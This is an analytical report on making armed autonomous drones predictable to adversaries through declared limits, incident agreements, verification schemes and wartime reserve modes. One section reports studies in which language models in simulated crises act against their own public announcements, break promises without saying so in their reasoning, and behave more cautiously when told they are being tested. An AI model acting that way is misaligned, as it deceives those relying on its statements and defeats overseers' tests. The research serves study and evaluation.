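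A state can also set zones that its own machines must stay out of. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests barring autonomous systems from demilitarised zones, airliner routes and areas of overlapping territorial claims. Accidents would be most dangerous in disputed areas, but Horowitz and Scharre warn that a government that keeps its forces out of one may seem to be giving up its claim.

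The best-known rules for encounters at sea date from the Cold War. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft made threatening passes. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out its terms. Ships must stay well clear of each other and not disrupt the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights at the other side's bridges. Spying ships must keep far enough away to avoid collisions. Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

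Apart from that notice, these rules govern how a ship behaves near another ship and reveal almost nothing about where it is going or why. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the agreement had no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Submarines depend on hiding, and such rules might have forced each side to reveal where its submarines were.

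The agreement also left the distance meant by "well clear" undefined and set up a committee to consider whether fixed distances would be practical. A vague rule gives an opponent no exact figure to exploit, and a captain can judge what it means in each encounter. But a drone's software needs a number, which an opponent could measure by approaching the drone repeatedly.

The agreement seems to have helped. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was judging his own navy's agreement, but CNAS's 2024 report also concludes that it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions. But Soviet warships were still shoving American ships in the 1980s.

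A second American-Soviet agreement, from 1989, is more relevant to the problem of a drone's lost link. A side that detects harmful interference with its command networks may tell the other, which must quickly stop the interference if it finds that its own forces are the cause. The two sides could also designate "Special Caution Areas" where their forces would stay in radio contact. Raynova writes that either side could end such an arrangement by giving notice.

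In April 2014, 21 Pacific states adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which New Zealand had first proposed twenty years earlier. Zhou (2014), in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, describes rules much like those of 1972, including one against simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars. The Code also lists English phrases and coloured flares for crews to use as signals. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* reports that the Code is not legally binding, and quotes an official who conceded that it would not stop anyone intent on causing trouble. Even so, Admiral Michelle Howard said in remarks published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command that an American and a Chinese warship had followed the Code when they met in the South China Sea.

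These rules do not fully cover machines. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. The two aircraft then collided and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to drones might not have saved this one, because the Russian pilot was harassing it on purpose.

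### The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would extend such rules to autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. They argue that the rules should govern a drone's visible behaviour, because outsiders can see what it does but cannot inspect its programming. States would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and might set up a hotline for incidents.

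Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre draw on prize law, which European states developed over several centuries to regulate the capture of ships in wartime. Captains at sea had to act without instructions from home, much as an autonomous drone does. Prize law therefore set out in advance which ships captains could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat captured crews.

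Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that broke one would hurt itself. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Prize law had the opposite incentive in the First World War, because submarines could follow it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack. It broke down, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A promise that drones will always show lights at night might fail for the same reason once a war began.

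Without waiting for a treaty, a state could declare that its autonomous ships will return fire but never fire first. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the result could be stable if every state adopted this "shoot-second posture". They compare it to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. But the posture depends on the machines recognising an attack. A drone that mistook one of the Code's signal flares for a missile would fire even though nobody had attacked.

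The 2021 report also suggests marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how independently they are operating. A state could fake such a marking, and a foreign crew might misread even an accurate one. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign crew would know much less about them. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

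Progress since 2021 has been mostly in research and discussion. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. One participant in the project's workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the technology is becoming useful to armies but its final form can still be influenced.

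The 2024 CNAS report proposed that the United States and its allies first declare rules for their own uncrewed systems, then seek small changes to existing agreements with China, and then negotiate a fuller set of rules. These would include radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft and a ban on blinding their navigation sensors. Either side could suspend any rule at any time, except a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. A right to suspend makes a declaration easier to issue but less reassuring in a crisis. CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise and warned that governments might set them aside in a full-blown crisis, partly because uncrewed systems would then offer a way to respond without risking lives.

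Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes the agreement as a possibility. He thinks it would work best in peacetime, and worries that disclosure might reveal capabilities or help an adversary make its own AI more reliable. The United States and China have a forum where they could discuss it. Their officers met in Honolulu in May 2026 and reviewed how the two sides had carried out existing rules for air and sea encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

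### Keeping a randomised drone inside its limits

Suppose the state declares that the drone will stay two kilometres from the boundary, but the commander still wants to randomise its route. Engineers can use one program to propose routes and manoeuvres, partly at random, and a second, which computer scientists often call a shield, to check each proposal and block any that would break the declared limits. The shield can be short and follow rules that a person wrote, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a recognition program that learned from pictures.

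The checking layer has to order a turn before the drone reaches the limit. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 280 metres, so if it is heading straight for the limit, it must start turning at least that far away. With another 100 metres for position error and 40 metres for a one-second delay, the checking layer has to order the turn about 420 metres before the limit, or 2.42 kilometres from the boundary.

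How the program handles a forbidden route also affects how predictable the drone is. Suppose the drone draws from 64 equally likely routes, of which the limit allows 8. If it draws a forbidden route, it should draw again until it gets a permitted one, so that each of the 8 is equally likely. If it instead defaulted to the same permitted route every time, it would fly that route 57 times in 64, or 89% of the time, and the navy would know where to wait. It is also better for the drone to choose its route before take-off, because swerving in mid-flight whenever it nears a limit would show the crew exactly where the limit is.

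Some limits are much harder to enforce. The checking layer can calculate the distance to the boundary from the drone's position, provided nobody has fed it false satellite signals, but it depends on a recognition program to tell whether a boat is a fishing boat. A second program trained on similar pictures would probably make many of the same mistakes. The state could choose a cruder limit that the drone can measure more reliably, such as never firing at anything shorter than 30 metres, but this would protect every small armed boat as well as most small fishing boats.

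### The cost in uncertainty

One way to measure how much advantage the commander loses by declaring a limit is to calculate how much uncertainty it removes for the navy. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If there are *N* equally likely routes, the uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits. Sixty-four routes give 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, and the navy would need the answers to six yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. A limit that leaves 8 routes reduces the uncertainty to 3 bits.

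Suppose each of the navy's boats can guard one route and always stops a drone that takes it.

| Routes left | Uncertainty | Chance that one boat stops the drone | Chance that eight boats stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 bits | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 5 bits | 3.1% | 25% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 6.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 12.5% | 100% |

Each bit lost doubles the chance of interception until the navy can cover every route. The commander might accept losing 3 bits against a navy with one boat, but the same loss would be disastrous against a navy with eight.

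Bits can also mislead when the routes are not equally likely. The uncertainty is then the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the routes, where *p* is the probability of each. If the drone takes one of the 8 routes half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, the uncertainty falls only from 3 bits to 2.4. But a single boat on the favourite route now stops the drone half the time, instead of one time in eight. The commander should therefore also check how often the navy's best plan would succeed.

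By this measure, a military can declare some of the most reassuring limits without revealing anything about the drone's flight. If the drone also picks one of eight take-off times at random, the navy faces 9 bits of uncertainty about its flight. The two-kilometre limit reduces this to 6 bits, but a promise never to fire first leaves it at 9 because it does not affect where or when the drone flies. The promise is still a disadvantage in a fight, because the drone has to let the enemy shoot first.

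The state also loses less by publishing an area limit than by having one. A drone choosing at random among all 64 routes would stay within a given 8 for three nights in a row only once in 512 times, so a crew that noticed the pattern would soon conclude that there was a limit, even if the state never announced it.

### Informing one observer while misleading another

Choosing a route at random does not control what the crew infers as the flight unfolds. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe a planner designed to control what an observer infers. It takes a list of goals the observer might suspect, then finds a plan whose visible effects fit at least *k* of them to hide the true goal, or at most *j* to reveal it. For example, a robot that builds either chairs or tables can show that it is building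 a chair by picking up the seat before the legs, since both kinds of furniture have legs.

That planner deals with one observer at a time. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, add a second, so that a machine can inform a friend while it misleads an enemy. The machine knows what each observer's sensors can tell apart. After every action, each observer keeps a list of all the situations that fit what it has seen so far. When the plan ends, the researchers count how many candidate goals remain possible for the enemy and for the friend. With *n* candidate goals, the score is

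(goals left for the enemy − goals left for the friend) / (*n* − 1).

A score of 1 means that the friend knows the goal and the enemy has ruled nothing out.

In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory a package came from, but not which package it is. The enemy cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs and the enemy has six, for a score of (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend knows which two they are and the enemy still has six possible pairs, so the score is 1.

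Kulkarni and colleagues tested two ways of finding such plans on six kinds of simulated problem. One finds the best-scoring plan of a given length. It did best on the three simpler kinds but could not run on the three more complex ones. The other searches for any plan that meets preset levels of hiding and revealing. It was faster and handled the complex problems, although 7 of 90 ran past a 20-minute limit. Its average scores on the complex problems were between 0.24 and 0.36. Those problems had five candidate goals, so the enemy typically ended up with only about one more possibility than the friend. These scores were still better than those of planners that only hid the goal or only revealed it.

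The commander could use this method to keep allied gunners from shooting down her drone. The gunners might have a decoder for its radio signals that the navy lacks. But the method does not solve her problem with the radar crew, because she wants to both reassure the crew and keep it guessing. Kulkarni and colleagues say there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensors. If the observers also start with the same beliefs, they will always have the same goals left on their lists, so every plan scores zero.

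With a single adversary, the commander has to reveal one fact and hide another. Suppose the drone has 12 equally likely destinations, 4 across the boundary and 8 on the home side. If its first few minutes of flight are consistent only with the 8 on the home side, the crew knows that the drone is not coming to attack them but still faces 3 bits of uncertainty about where it is going. The 2018 planner has most of the necessary parts. It can reveal a goal or hide the next actions from an observer who already knows the goal, but it treats these as separate problems, and the commander would need to do both in the same flight.

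She would also need the reassurance to come early. The truck's score depends only on what the observers believe at the end, so a plan could score well even if it alarmed a friend until the last minute. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, score a plan after each step and can give the early steps more weight. In their tests, plans that made their goals clearer were generally less efficient. A drone that first flies inland to show it is not attacking will burn fuel and have less time on patrol. Persiani and Hellström also point out that observers judge a machine by how they think it works. If the crew members wrongly believe the drone carries long-range missiles, flying inland will not reassure them.

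### Acting just outside the limits

The main objection to a declared envelope is that an opponent will exploit whatever the limits allow. If the drone never enters the two-kilometre strip, the navy can put armed boats there. If the drone fires only when fired upon, the navy can ram it or jam it. The Reaper over the Black Sea was not autonomous and had no published envelope, but its loss shows that an opponent can destroy a drone without firing a shot. An opponent can exploit a warning period just as easily, because a boat travelling at 40 knots covers 1.2 kilometres in 60 seconds.

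Soldiers on the border between India and China have also worked around agreed limits. The two countries had agreed to restrict weapons there, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs, and soldiers on both sides died. CNAS's 2024 report suggests that more would have died without the agreements. A limit can therefore be worth having even if an opponent works around it, provided the workaround does less harm than the fight it replaced.

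The state could keep its true margins secret. It might publish the two-kilometre limit but turn the drone back anywhere from two to four kilometres out, so the navy cannot wait at a known turning point. It could also say that the drone will call for help if a warship comes too close, without saying how close. But a fixed secret distance will not stay secret for long. If the navy knows the distance is between zero and four kilometres, it can send a ship to the middle of that range, see whether the drone reacts, and repeat the test in the half that must contain the distance. Five tests narrow the range to 125 metres.

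Varying the response makes such tests less useful. Suppose the navy gains 1 point when a boat in the strip is left alone and loses 4 when the drone calls a patrol ship that seizes the boat. If the drone calls with probability *r*, the navy gains 1 − 5*r* on average, so it loses by sending boats once *r* is above 20%. It would also need roughly 140 tests to tell a 20% chance of a call from a 30% chance at the usual scientific level of confidence, and would lose dozens of boats doing so. But near the limit, a surprise is also most likely to look like an attack, so the commander should randomise only among mild responses, such as following, radioing or calling for help, and keep the rule about firing fixed.

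A third possibility is to declare only what the drone will not do. The navy could bring down the drone that descended to inspect silent boats because it could rely on the drone to descend. A promise not to fire first gives an enemy no such reaction to trigger. But the state would have to give up declarations meant to deter, including the promise to fire back that Horowitz and Scharre suggest. Too many prohibitions can also make the drone's reaction predictable. If it may not fire first, enter the strip or let a warship come within a kilometre, it can only retreat when a warship approaches. Two warships could then drive it towards a missile boat.

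The limits apply only to the drone, so the state can use other forces to cover what the drone leaves open. The commander could send a crewed patrol boat into the strip on random nights, so that the navy could no longer count on finding the strip empty. But she would need boats and crews to spare, and a shortage of crewed boats may be why the state bought drones.

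## Why would an adversary believe the declaration?

The coastal state has declared that its drone will stay two kilometres from the boundary and will not fire first. A government planning a surprise attack would publish the same words. In Fearon's terms, the state has sunk no costs, because the declaration is free to publish, and has barely tied its hands, because it would suffer little for breaking its word. The navy can still believe a declaration that is free to make when the state has no reason to lie, such as an announcement of which side its ships will pass on, but a state that plans to attack has an obvious reason to lie about it.

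The declaration also concerns software, which the radar crew cannot see. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that an autonomous weapon may look the same as a remotely operated one, and that the difference may be "just a setting". Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A software update can therefore make a true declaration false overnight without changing how the drone looks.

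### What the crew can learn by watching

Suppose the crew records all *n* encounters in which the drone could have broken its limits, and it never does. If each encounter independently has a chance *p* of a breach, the chance of no breaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*.

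After 300 encounters without a breach, the breach rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in the next 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean encounters so far | Breach rate could be as high as | Chance of a breach in the next 100, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

At one encounter a night, 3,000 encounters would take more than eight years. A fleet of 100 drones with the same software could produce that many in a month, but encounters on the same night, in the same weather and with the same boats, are not fully independent. If the state updates the software every 30 nights, a crew that has one encounter a night never sees more than 30 with any one version, and can only conclude that the breach rate is below about 10%.

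An adversary also needs many observations to check declared odds. It takes about 100 flights to tell a drone that goes north with probability 4/11 from one that goes north half the time, if the crew accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of spotting the difference. In the patrol game, where the state gained by committing to a close patrol on 40% of nights, the navy would need about 190 nights to tell 40% from 50% by the same standard.

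All these figures assume that future encounters will resemble past ones. That is roughly true for software faults as long as the software, the waters and the traffic stay the same, but not for a crisis. If only 10 of the 300 encounters were tense, the breach rate in tense encounters could be as high as 26%, and if none were, the record provides no upper limit on that rate.

Past encounters do not predict how a drone will behave if the state is lying about it. A state that plans to attack in the spring will keep its drone behind the declared line all winter, as an honest state would. Suppose an opposing navy initially puts the chance of such a plan at 10%. Three hundred encounters in which the drone stays behind the line are equally likely with or without the plan, so the navy's estimate should still be 10% afterwards. Watching the drone can therefore expose a careless state, but it cannot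 rule out that a patient one is holding back a wartime mode.

### Limits the crew can see

A drone without missiles cannot fire them, whatever its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings show that a vehicle can carry weapons. Inspectors could confirm that these are missing by visiting bases and watching exercises, without learning much about the software. But the state armed its drone to deter boats from crossing, and an unarmed drone would not deter them. Even without visible weapons, the drone could carry explosives inside its body or crash into a ship.

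Limiting the drone's fuel would only partly reassure an adversary. Suppose the drone flies at 40 metres a second, or 144 kilometres an hour, and takes half an hour to reach its patrol area, spends an hour there and takes half an hour to return. It needs two hours of fuel, which on a one-way attack would take it 288 kilometres, or 216 kilometres past the patrol area. A small tank would keep it from reaching a city far inland, but not the radar station on the coast. The navy could also work out from the fuel limit when the drone has to turn for home, and the state might be able to fit a bigger tank overnight.

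### Letting inspectors in

The state could instead let foreign engineers read the software. They could check the short program that enforces the two-kilometre rule, but they couldn't check how the recognition program would treat every boat. A copy of the software would also help the navy find ways to fool the drone.

Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expected armed forces to find software inspections far too intrusive. Altmann adds that even a successful inspection would prove little, because the owner could upload modified software soon after the inspectors left.

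A test flight would give away less, because inspectors could send the drone towards a practice boundary and watch it turn back without seeing any code. This would show that the drone can obey the limit, but not that it will do so when nobody is testing it.

States have also become less willing to accept inspectors of any kind. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which covered American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

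Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. But armies can probably give up those weapons more easily than they could give up drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams their communications.

In war, the enemy can sometimes inspect crashed drones. Kallenborn explains that finding no way for a drone to receive commands would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously, and finding no specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it could not. Reactions too fast for a person, or swarms too large for people to steer, are weaker evidence of autonomy. An owner can conceal or destroy much of this evidence with encryption or a self-destruct charge. The evidence also concerns whether a person or the drone chose the target, so the enemy can learn little from it about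 whether the drone kept to a declared limit unless its flight log survives.

### Sealed records and software fingerprints

Gubrud and Altmann's solution was to check attacks afterwards. They were designing a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones, so they needed proof that a person had ordered each attack. Their scheme would work like this:

1. The state records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It keeps this record to itself.
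2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the time and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. The operator's console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires. If the order came before the shot and the weapon holds the right hash, the two were in contact at the time.
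4. Inspectors collect the hashes. If anyone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record, and the inspectors calculate its hash again to see whether it matches.

Altmann suggests that inspectors wait until the record of an attack no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. They could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks.

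The patrol drone has no operator to film, but the state could use the same method for its flight logs. Each morning, the state would send a neutral office the hash of the previous night's log. If the navy claimed that the drone had crossed the line on 3 May, the state could produce that night's log and prove that it had not changed the log since sending the hash. This would disclose only that flight, without revealing anything about the next one.

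The hash does not prove that the log was true to begin with. The state could invent a log before sealing it, or feed the drone false position signals, so the glass box would have to take its own measurements. Altmann says that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat. Even a perfect record would arrive too late to protect a ship that had already been attacked, so it would help mainly by making a breach harder to deny.

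A state can also commit to a declaration before revealing its contents. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe. Suppose the coastal state lists the base and weapons of each of its 100 drones, hashes each entry separately and gives the navy all the hashes. The navy picks some entries, the state reveals them, and inspectors visit those drones. If 10 entries are false, checking 5 has a 42% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 has a 90% chance. Each check reveals where one drone is based. The state could cheat by leaving some drones off the list.

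It would also have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, if a drone could be at any one of only 64 bases, the navy could hash all 64 possible entries and see which one matched.

Hashing the drone's software would reveal an overnight update, because the resulting code would no longer match the one from the version inspectors had tested. But the state could program the drone to transmit the old code, so someone the navy trusts, or a device the state cannot tamper with, has to calculate the hash.

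*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tamper-resistant chips that might verify which behaviour limits a drone's software contains. The chips are meant mainly for data centres, and the report calls their use in drones more speculative. Proving that the chip is really part of the system is difficult, because a drone could carry a genuine chip while a different computer flew it.

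A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers chips that accept an update only if all or most parties to an agreement have signed it. This would stop the state from changing the drone's limits overnight, but it would let the navy block an urgent repair. According to the report, an owner might cheat by installing the agreed update, proving it had done so and then going back to the old version, unless the chip prevented this. The owner might also claim that some chips were missing and use them in secret. Inspectors would still have to examine chips at random for signs of tampering.

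The companion report generally favours chips that only report their owner's activity over chips that enforce the rules. If one side stops reporting, the other can abandon the agreement at once, so cheating brings only a small lead. The report makes an exception for cases where a brief breach could be decisive, which it treats as unlikely in a race to develop AI. Such a breach is much easier to imagine with armed drones, since a surprise attack on a harbour might be over within an hour.

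### Accepting a weakness on purpose

A declared limit can impress an adversary because it makes the drone worse at fighting. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, models a state that knows its own strength better than its opponent does. The state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and can reduce its own combat effectiveness at the same time. If a strong state can still fight well with the handicap and a weak one cannot, stronger states will accept larger handicaps, and the opponent can infer a state's strength from the size of its handicap.

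Suppose the coastal state claims a fishing ground worth 100 to it and would suffer losses of 30 in a war over the claim. A strong state wins the war 80% of the time at full strength and 70% of the time if it promises never to fire first. For a weak state, the figures are 50% and 20%. The navy goes to war half the time if the state keeps its full strength, but only 40% of the time if the state makes the promise, because the navy takes the promise as a sign that the state is strong.

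A strong state that accepts the limit gets 100 when the navy gives way and 70 − 30, or 40, on average when it fights. That makes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40, or 76. The other averages work out the same way:

| | Keeps full strength | Accepts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 75 | 76 |
| Weak state | 60 | 56 |

The strong state does slightly better with the limit and the weak state does worse, so only the strong state accepts it. The weak state refuses only because the navy still sometimes fights a state that has accepted the limit. If the navy always gave way, a weak state would accept the limit too and get the full 100.

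Reich's example is Abraham Lincoln's decision in the summer of 1862 to delay the Emancipation Proclamation. Freeing slaves in Confederate territory would have helped the Union, but its army had just suffered a series of defeats, and Secretary of State William Seward warned that Britain and France might see the move as desperate and intervene. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam. Two senior British ministers still responded to the Proclamation by calling for intervention again, so the delay had not fully reassured them about Union strength.

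The handicap is evidence of strength, but a strong state might accept a limit and still plan to attack. The opponent must also see the handicap and believe that it will last into the war. A state that keeps its missile boats in a port three days' sailing away is visibly handicapped for those three days. A line of code that stops a drone from firing first is a handicap only until someone deletes it, so a weak state could copy the signal without giving anything up. Reich's model therefore gives a state a reason to accept real limits, but the opponent would still need some way to check the ones in software.

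### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no public record of armed drones making declarations and then keeping or breaking them, but they can have language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do this many times in simulated crises. The early results were discouraging. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies from 2024 in which models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern in wargames between invented countries. The studies also found that rewording a prompt or just running it again changed the models' decisions.

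Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, compared words with actions directly. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model publicly announced what it would do and privately chose what it did. The two matched about 70% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 matched more often than that overall, but its record depended heavily on the stakes:

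| Level of Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A rival that had watched only the quiet turns would have badly misjudged the rest. But the table may exaggerate the change, because it seems to sort turns by what Claude did. Aggressive actions are more likely to exceed their announcements because more of the possible announcements are milder than they are. A rival hears the announcement first and needs to know how often a mild announcement is followed by an aggressive action, which is a different percentage.

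GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models, which predicted its restraint and exploited it. In games with a deadline it became far more aggressive and won six of eight, though Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had built a record of restraint over 18 turns, sometimes doing much less than it announced. On the next turn it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and did exactly that, and a random accident built into the game turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, misled partly by how often GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through.

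Models also break promises in much simpler settings. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a public announcement written by the researchers, then let them act privately in games such as sharing a fishery or paying for a public good. The models acted against the announcement in about 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning this in their reasoning. But they had not chosen to make these promises, and the games did not punish them for breaking them. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a strategy game and sent each other many diplomatic messages. They almost never trusted these messages, which was sensible because the rules let a player launch a nuclear weapon during a ceasefire.

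Testing a model openly may not reveal how it behaves otherwise. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The strongest influence on 17 of the models was the chance of success without the sentence, while civilian casualties became the strongest influence on 12 when it was added. A foreign inspector who announced a test might see the more cautious behaviour and expect it in a crisis. However, the cue was unusually blunt, and a real test might be harder to recognise.

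Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models thousands of questions about nuclear policy, five times each, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. The researchers caused some of this variation by using a setting that makes answers partly random and by shuffling the options each time. The language of the prompt can also change a model's answer. In one scenario in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear weapon 93% of the time when the prompt was in English and 17% of the time when it was in Japanese. Five of the nine models tested launched in most conditions regardless of language.

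In these experiments, the researchers changed the deadline, the wording or the language but kept the same model. A software fingerprint would presumably have matched throughout, so a rival could not have used it to predict the change in behaviour.

These results don't give the navy a breach rate for the drone. The models answered written questions about invented or simplified crises, with no sensors, weapons or real losses, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. A drone that recognises boats is also very different from a chatbot. Most of these models could choose any action on the list, whereas the drone has a separate program that blocks forbidden ones. If that program works and nobody replaces it, the drone will stay two kilometres from the boundary even when the rest of its software selects a course across it.

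## Can one system be readable in peacetime and unpredictable in war?

A drone that always stays two kilometres from the boundary is reassuring in peacetime but of little use in a war if the coastal state wants to attack the fuel depot on the other side. If war comes, the commander will lift the limit. She would also like the drone to fly and transmit in ways that the navy has never recorded. Militaries already do something similar with radars, radios and jammers.

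### Wartime reserve modes

An opponent that has recorded a radar's signals can learn to recognise the radar and design jamming against it, as Israel did in the Bekaa Valley. A military can therefore use some signals in peacetime and save others for war. *JP 3-85*, an American military doctrine publication on electromagnetic warfare, calls the saved signals "wartime reserve modes". The term covers hidden features of sensors, communications, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. These features help in battle "if unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", but an opponent that learned of them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

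American F-35 fighters may have met such a mode in 2022. Twelve flew to Germany that February, days before Russia invaded Ukraine, to collect electronic data on missile sites and aircraft in the region. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing's commander, describes a jet that failed to identify an SA-20 surface-to-air missile system, although he knew from intelligence what it was. He thought the SA-20 was "potentially" in a war reserve mode that his side had not seen before. The jet flagged the object as unknown, and troops updated the data and reloaded them into the aircraft. After that, NATO aircraft could recognise and locate the system.

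If Andrle was right, the mode gave its owner an advantage only until NATO updated its data. The mode disguised the battery's signals, but NATO still knew that it was an air-defence battery and roughly where it was.

The state could hold back much more than a drone's radio signals, including its attack routes, its top speed and how it works with other drones. Because these depend largely on software, the state could store several wartime modes and switch to the next whenever the navy worked out the current one.

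### The 2018 American strategy

The United States has also tried to be both readable and unpredictable. Its 2018 National Defense Strategy, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Dynamic Force Employment*, called on the military to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable". This meant letting other countries know what America would defend while keeping adversaries from knowing where its ships and aircraft would be next month.

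The strategy used "dynamic force employment", which replaced some routine deployments, planned years ahead, with shorter and less regular ones. Rodihan, Crouch and Fairbanks (2021), in *Predictable Strategy and Unpredictable Operations*, explain that the United States also took this approach because it did not have enough forces to be everywhere, and hoped that uncertainty would make up for having fewer stationed abroad.

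*What to Expect When You Don't Want Your Adversaries to Know* (Meyerle and MacSleyne, 2021) describes how the policy worked in practice. The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman came home in July 2018 after only three months at sea, and an admiral suggested it might leave again at any time. Carriers later operated in the far north, and fighters flew to Japan for exercises at short notice. Meyerle and MacSleyne credit the policy with making American forces more flexible and better at working with allies.

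But some European allies complained that the northern deployments sent mixed messages about America's presence. Sailors' families had to be ready for sudden departures. Confrontation with Iran in 2019 and 2020 brought back long deployments to the Middle East, and the carrier Nimitz spent a record ten months at sea. Meyerle and MacSleyne thought most deployments should stay predictable.

Whether the policy deterred anyone is harder to say. RAND's *Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?* rates four ways of making an adversary less sure how America would fight. The ratings are for how likely each is to help deter attacks on allies:

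| Approach | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular deployments | Low | Low |
| Openly showing new ways of fighting | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bluffing about having several options | Moderate | Low |
| Regularly revealing secret capabilities | Low | Low |

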